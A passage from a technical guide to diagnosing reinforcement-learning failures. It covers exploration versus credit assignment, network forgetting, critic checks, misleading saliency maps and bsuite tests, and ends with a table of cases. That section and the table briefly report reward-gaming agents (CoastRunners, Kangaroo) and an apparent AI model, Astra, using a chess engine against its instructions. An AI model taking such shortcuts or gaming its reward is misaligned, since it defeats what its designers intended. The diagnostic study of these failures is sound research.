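Designers without a good policy to restart from can search the agent's past games for good play. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the average return of the agent's best 5 per cent of games with that of its learned policy. A large gap means that the agent has come across good play but hasn't learned to repeat it. A small gap and a low score mean that it has hardly come across any good play.

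Across several games and two algorithms, PPO and deep Q-learning, the agent's best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. The gap was large even in Montezuma's Revenge, which researchers usually treat as an exploration problem. The agent's average return there stayed near zero even though it had played many better games. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised returns but also widened the gap.

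Some of this gap is luck, because any policy with variable results has best games that score above its average. In the two-prize corridor, random play averages 1.56 points, but its best 5 per cent of games should all score 10. In games without chance events, Berseth therefore also replays the best sequence of moves, which is certain to earn the same score again. Switching off the agent's random exploratory moves also helps identify the cause. In a simplified version of Breakout, this brought the learned policy close to the best experience, so much of the gap there came from the random moves rather than from a failure to learn.

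The restart test and Berseth's measure can also give different diagnoses. The corridor agent with the exploration fault probably reached the large prize several times early on, so its best game scores 10 and its learned policy scores 1. Berseth's measure therefore indicates that the agent failed to learn from good experience, while the restart test indicates an exploration fault. Both diagnoses are reasonable for an agent that succeeded a few times and then stopped succeeding. If designers count only recent games, the gap between the two scores disappears, because the agent no longer reaches the right-hand end.

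Giving an agent good experience can reveal a second fault. *Curious Explorer* (2021) tested two policy gradient methods on chains of decisions with rare rewards, and let training games start from states that an exploring program had reached. On chains 20 decisions long, this greatly helped TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method, got no reward with or without these starting states, so exploration can't have been its only problem.

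Adding random moves is a weaker test, because designers still can't rule out an exploration failure if it doesn't help. Nguyen and colleagues suspected too little exploration because their Q-learning agent's policy hardly changed from the start of training. They made between 20 and 50 per cent of its actions random, but this made almost no difference to how the policy changed. Rescaling the reward did produce the changes they expected.

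### When a good policy drifts because the network forgets

A restarted agent can also drift away because its network forgets. The same parameters control play in every part of a game, so learning the opening can damage the agent's play in later parts, which it then has to relearn when it gets there. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in NetHack in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They began with a network that had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps and scored over 5,000 points.

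Ordinary reinforcement learning made this network worse, and it didn't recover. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original policy, the network's score rose to over 10,000. The first result would have counted as a credit assignment failure under the restart test, even though the same learning algorithm could improve the policy once the network stopped forgetting.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents first learned to play from the seventh room onward and then had to play the whole game. They learned faster and reached a higher final score when they were made to keep imitating their original policy on stored examples from the later rooms. The benefit appeared at around 20 million steps, when the agents began to reach those rooms.

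Designers should therefore run the restart twice, with and without a penalty for departing from the original policy. If the agent drifts only without the penalty and improves with it, forgetting is the likely cause. But a strong penalty would keep any agent close to its original policy, even one with faulty credit assignment. To check for this, designers can gradually weaken the penalty and see whether the agent keeps its gains.

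Forgetting and a short horizon can also act together. NetHack has a puzzle level based on the game Sokoban, and solving it brings no immediate reward. Wołczyk and colleagues weren't surprised that the agent lost the ability to solve it during ordinary training, since other behaviour brought reward sooner.

Designers who load the intended policy should also train the critic on games played by that policy before allowing the policy to change. Otherwise, even a sound learning algorithm begins with something like the corridor's broken critic.

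### Step 4: checking the critic and the discount factor

For the corridor agent, comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns identifies the broken critic as the cause. When the agent walks right, the critic predicts a return of 0, but the agent gets 7.5. Raising λ to 0.95 makes γλ about 0.94, which is high enough for the restarted agent to keep walking right even though the critic is still broken.

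A critic's predictions can match the returns even when the agent has a fault. The agent with the exploration fault always takes the small prize, and its critic correctly predicts 0.99, but the critic's predictions for the other end may be wrong. Designers should therefore also check the predictions in games that follow the intended policy.

Changing γ can mislead designers who skip the first diagnostic step. At γ = 0.999, under random play in the corridor, a first move right is worth 1.54 and a first move left 1.18, whereas at 0.99 the left move is worth more. Raising γ could therefore fix the exploration failure, even though the large prize was already worth more than seven times as much as the small one at the old γ. A designer who sees this fix work might wrongly conclude that the old γ made the small prize the better choice.

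A critic can be examined in more detail if it estimates each kind of reward separately. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used such estimates in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to explain why an agent directly below a treasure kept pushing against a wall. The estimates predicted that the agent would collect gold as well as treasure if it stayed in the game.

The learning method was at fault because it estimated the value of each kind of reward as if the agent would then pursue only that kind. One estimate was based on the agent going for the gold and another on it taking the treasure, so their sum counted rewards the agent's own policy would never collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected this by updating every estimate with the action that had the highest total value. They proved that the separate values then converge to the right ones when the learner stores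 them in a table.

MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added separate value estimates for each part of the reward to an actor–critic method without much effect on its performance. In CoastRunners, these estimates would show how much of the boat's expected return came from hitting targets and how much from finishing the race. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines reward decomposition with summaries of how the agent plays.

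*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits an estimate by time, and *TalkToAgent* (2025) offers both kinds of breakdown. Suppose the designers place two corridor agents ten steps to the right of the start. One has γ = 0.9 and has seen the large prize, so its estimate should include 10 points on the twentieth step. The other has never reached the large prize, so its estimate should include only the small one. Both agents go left from the start, but the breakdown distinguishes a bad discount factor from an exploration failure.

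All these methods describe the critic. In CoinRun, the critic and the policy learned different things, so designers still need to test what the agent does.

### Moving objects instead of trusting importance maps

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, were misleading in Pong, and researchers have relied on them for many other agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that 11 papers used such maps to support 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

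Atrey and colleagues tested several claims of this kind using versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly. In Breakout, the ball can pass through a gap in the bricks and destroy them from behind, and people often say that agents learn to aim for the gap. The saliency map did highlight the gap, but when they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became stronger or weaker depending on the gap's position. If the agent had learned to recognize gaps in general, the highlighting should have followed the gap.

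In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward in every case, often because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. They also moved enemies closer to the player and further away, which barely changed how strongly the map highlighted them. They conclude that the maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them.

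Atrey and colleagues warn that a change can alter more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the large prize in the two-prize corridor to ten steps from the start would change both its location and the delay before the reward. The mirror-image corridor is a cleaner test of whether the agent has learned a direction, because all the distances stay the same.

### Testing the learning algorithm on small problems

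If the restart points to credit assignment or exploration, the next step is to check whether the learning algorithm has the same trouble elsewhere. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) provide a set of small tests for this, called bsuite, which they compare to the unit tests programmers use to check one part of a program at a time. Each bsuite test takes less than 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

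The main exploration test, deep sea, is a square grid of up to 50 rows. The agent moves down one row at a time and chooses left or right. Each step right carries a tiny penalty, but only an agent that goes right every time gets the reward of 1. On the largest grid, random play would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ games.

The umbrella length test measures credit assignment. Only the first decision matters, and up to 100 steps of unrelated events follow before its result arrives. An agent can easily try both options, but it may struggle to work out that the first decision caused the result. Another test concerns the discounting horizon, and several small control tasks test generalization, among other things.

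Ordinary deep Q-learning did quite well on credit assignment and generalization but very badly on exploration. A version that trains several networks and uses their disagreement to guide exploration did much better on the exploration tests and almost the same on the others. This is good evidence that the exploration tests measure exploration.

A memory test pointed to an even more specific cause. An actor–critic agent could remember a signal for up to 30 steps but guessed at random beyond that. This limit exactly matched the number of steps over which training passed errors back through the network's memory.

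Osband and colleagues list some of the tests under both credit assignment and generalization, so the tests aren't completely separate. Passing them also doesn't show that an algorithm can assign credit in long games, because the umbrella test runs for at most 100 steps, while a missed gate in Skiing can affect the reward more than 1,000 steps later.

### No intended policy, or several faults

The procedure requires an intended policy to score, and in many games nobody can write one down. Designers can instead score a stand-in, such as recorded human games, a hand-written program, or a search program with far more computing time than the agent. The stand-in's score is a lower limit on what good play can earn. If it is higher than the learned policy's score, the designers know the agent could do better, but if it is lower, they can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the stand-in is weak.

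Designers also need a measure of good play apart from the training reward. Booth and colleagues could count the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but they acknowledge that many tasks have no such measure. For those tasks, designers can ask people to watch the games and judge which policy is closer to what the designers wanted.

Several faults can also occur together. If the corridor agent is trained with both γ = 0.9 and too little exploration, the first step identifies the discount factor as a fault. Raising γ to 0.99 fixes that fault, but the agent may still go left because it explores too little. This doesn't mean the first diagnosis was wrong. The designers should repeat the procedure from the beginning after each repair, with several training runs each time, because one run may succeed or fail by chance.

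### The cases compared

The first step settles the cause in CoastRunners, gives a tie for Leela Chess Zero, and rules out the reward as the cause in the wolf game. Nobody seems to have restarted the wolf's training from a policy that can already hunt, so the case for an exploration failure rests on the report that longer training helped.

The evidence from Pommerman is better because action pruning and Backplay both came close to a restart, although each also made credit assignment easier. A clearer test would start with an agent that uses bombs well, restore the normal rules and starting positions, and check whether the agent keeps using bombs.

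The second step identifies the cause for CoinRun and for the Pommerman agents that waited for SimpleAgent to blow itself up, and the fourth identifies it for Pong.

The procedure fits Astra's chess games least well. The score in the instructions would count as misspecified under the first step, but Astra didn't learn from that score. Changing the wording of the instructions can narrow down the explanations, but it can't replace a test of the rewards Astra did learn from, which aren't public.

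| Case | Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding evidence | Repair | Test still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Boat circles and never finishes | Misspecified reward | Circling outscores racing without discounting | Reward finishing and remove repeatable target points | Train from circling and racing policies under old and new scores |
| Wolf and sheep | Wolf runs into a boulder | Exploration failure, made worse by the penalties | Good hunting scores more; longer training reportedly worked | Smaller time penalty; sheep start closer | Restart from a wolf that can hunt |
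| Hungry Thirsty | Agent stays at the water | Misspecified reward | Best policy for the reward fails the task | Use the true score | Same study in larger games |
| Pommerman, no bombs | Agent hides | Exploration failure, perhaps with faulty credit | PPO learns once suicidal moves are gone or games start near the end | Action pruning, later starting points or a fading bonus | Restart from a skilled bomber under normal rules |
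| Pommerman, SimpleAgent | Agent waits for the opponent's mistakes | Overfitting to an opponent | Win rate rises in training and falls against the original version | More varied and careful opponents | Same training with one opponent and with many |
| Skiing | Skier hardly moves | Low γ or noisy credit, depending on the agent | Finishing is barely better than stalling at γ = 0.99; a high γ works with a stable learner | High γ with stable learning, or credit moved to the gates | Restart from a skilled skier at several values of γ |
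| Dota 2 | Team stays in one lane | Unclear: short horizon or exploration | None; random lane assignment later made little difference | Unknown | Change only γ from the same saved agent |
| NetHack | Play collapses above γ = 0.9995 | Probably noisy returns | Scores rise with γ, then collapse | Lower γ or larger batches | Same γ with larger batches |
| Leela Chess Zero | Program delays won endgames | No reward for speed | Quick and slow wins score the same | Small, capped bonus for shorter wins | Count wins lost through delay |
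| CoinRun | Agent runs past the coin | Goal misgeneralization | Skill remains when the coin moves | Vary the coin's position in training | Formal test for a goal on CoinRun itself |
| Pong | Agent fails when the opponent is invisible | False cue | Score falls to the level of random play | Remove the opponent from the agent's input | Train ordinary networks with the opponent sometimes hidden |
| Kangaroo | Agent punches monkeys instead of climbing | Misspecified reward | Punching earns more than the rescue | Reward progress towards the joey | Restart from a climbing policy under the old score |
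| Astra at chess | Model uses an engine | Ambiguous request or a habit from training | A short definition nearly stops it | State clearly what help is allowed | Compare models trained with and without rewarded shortcuts |
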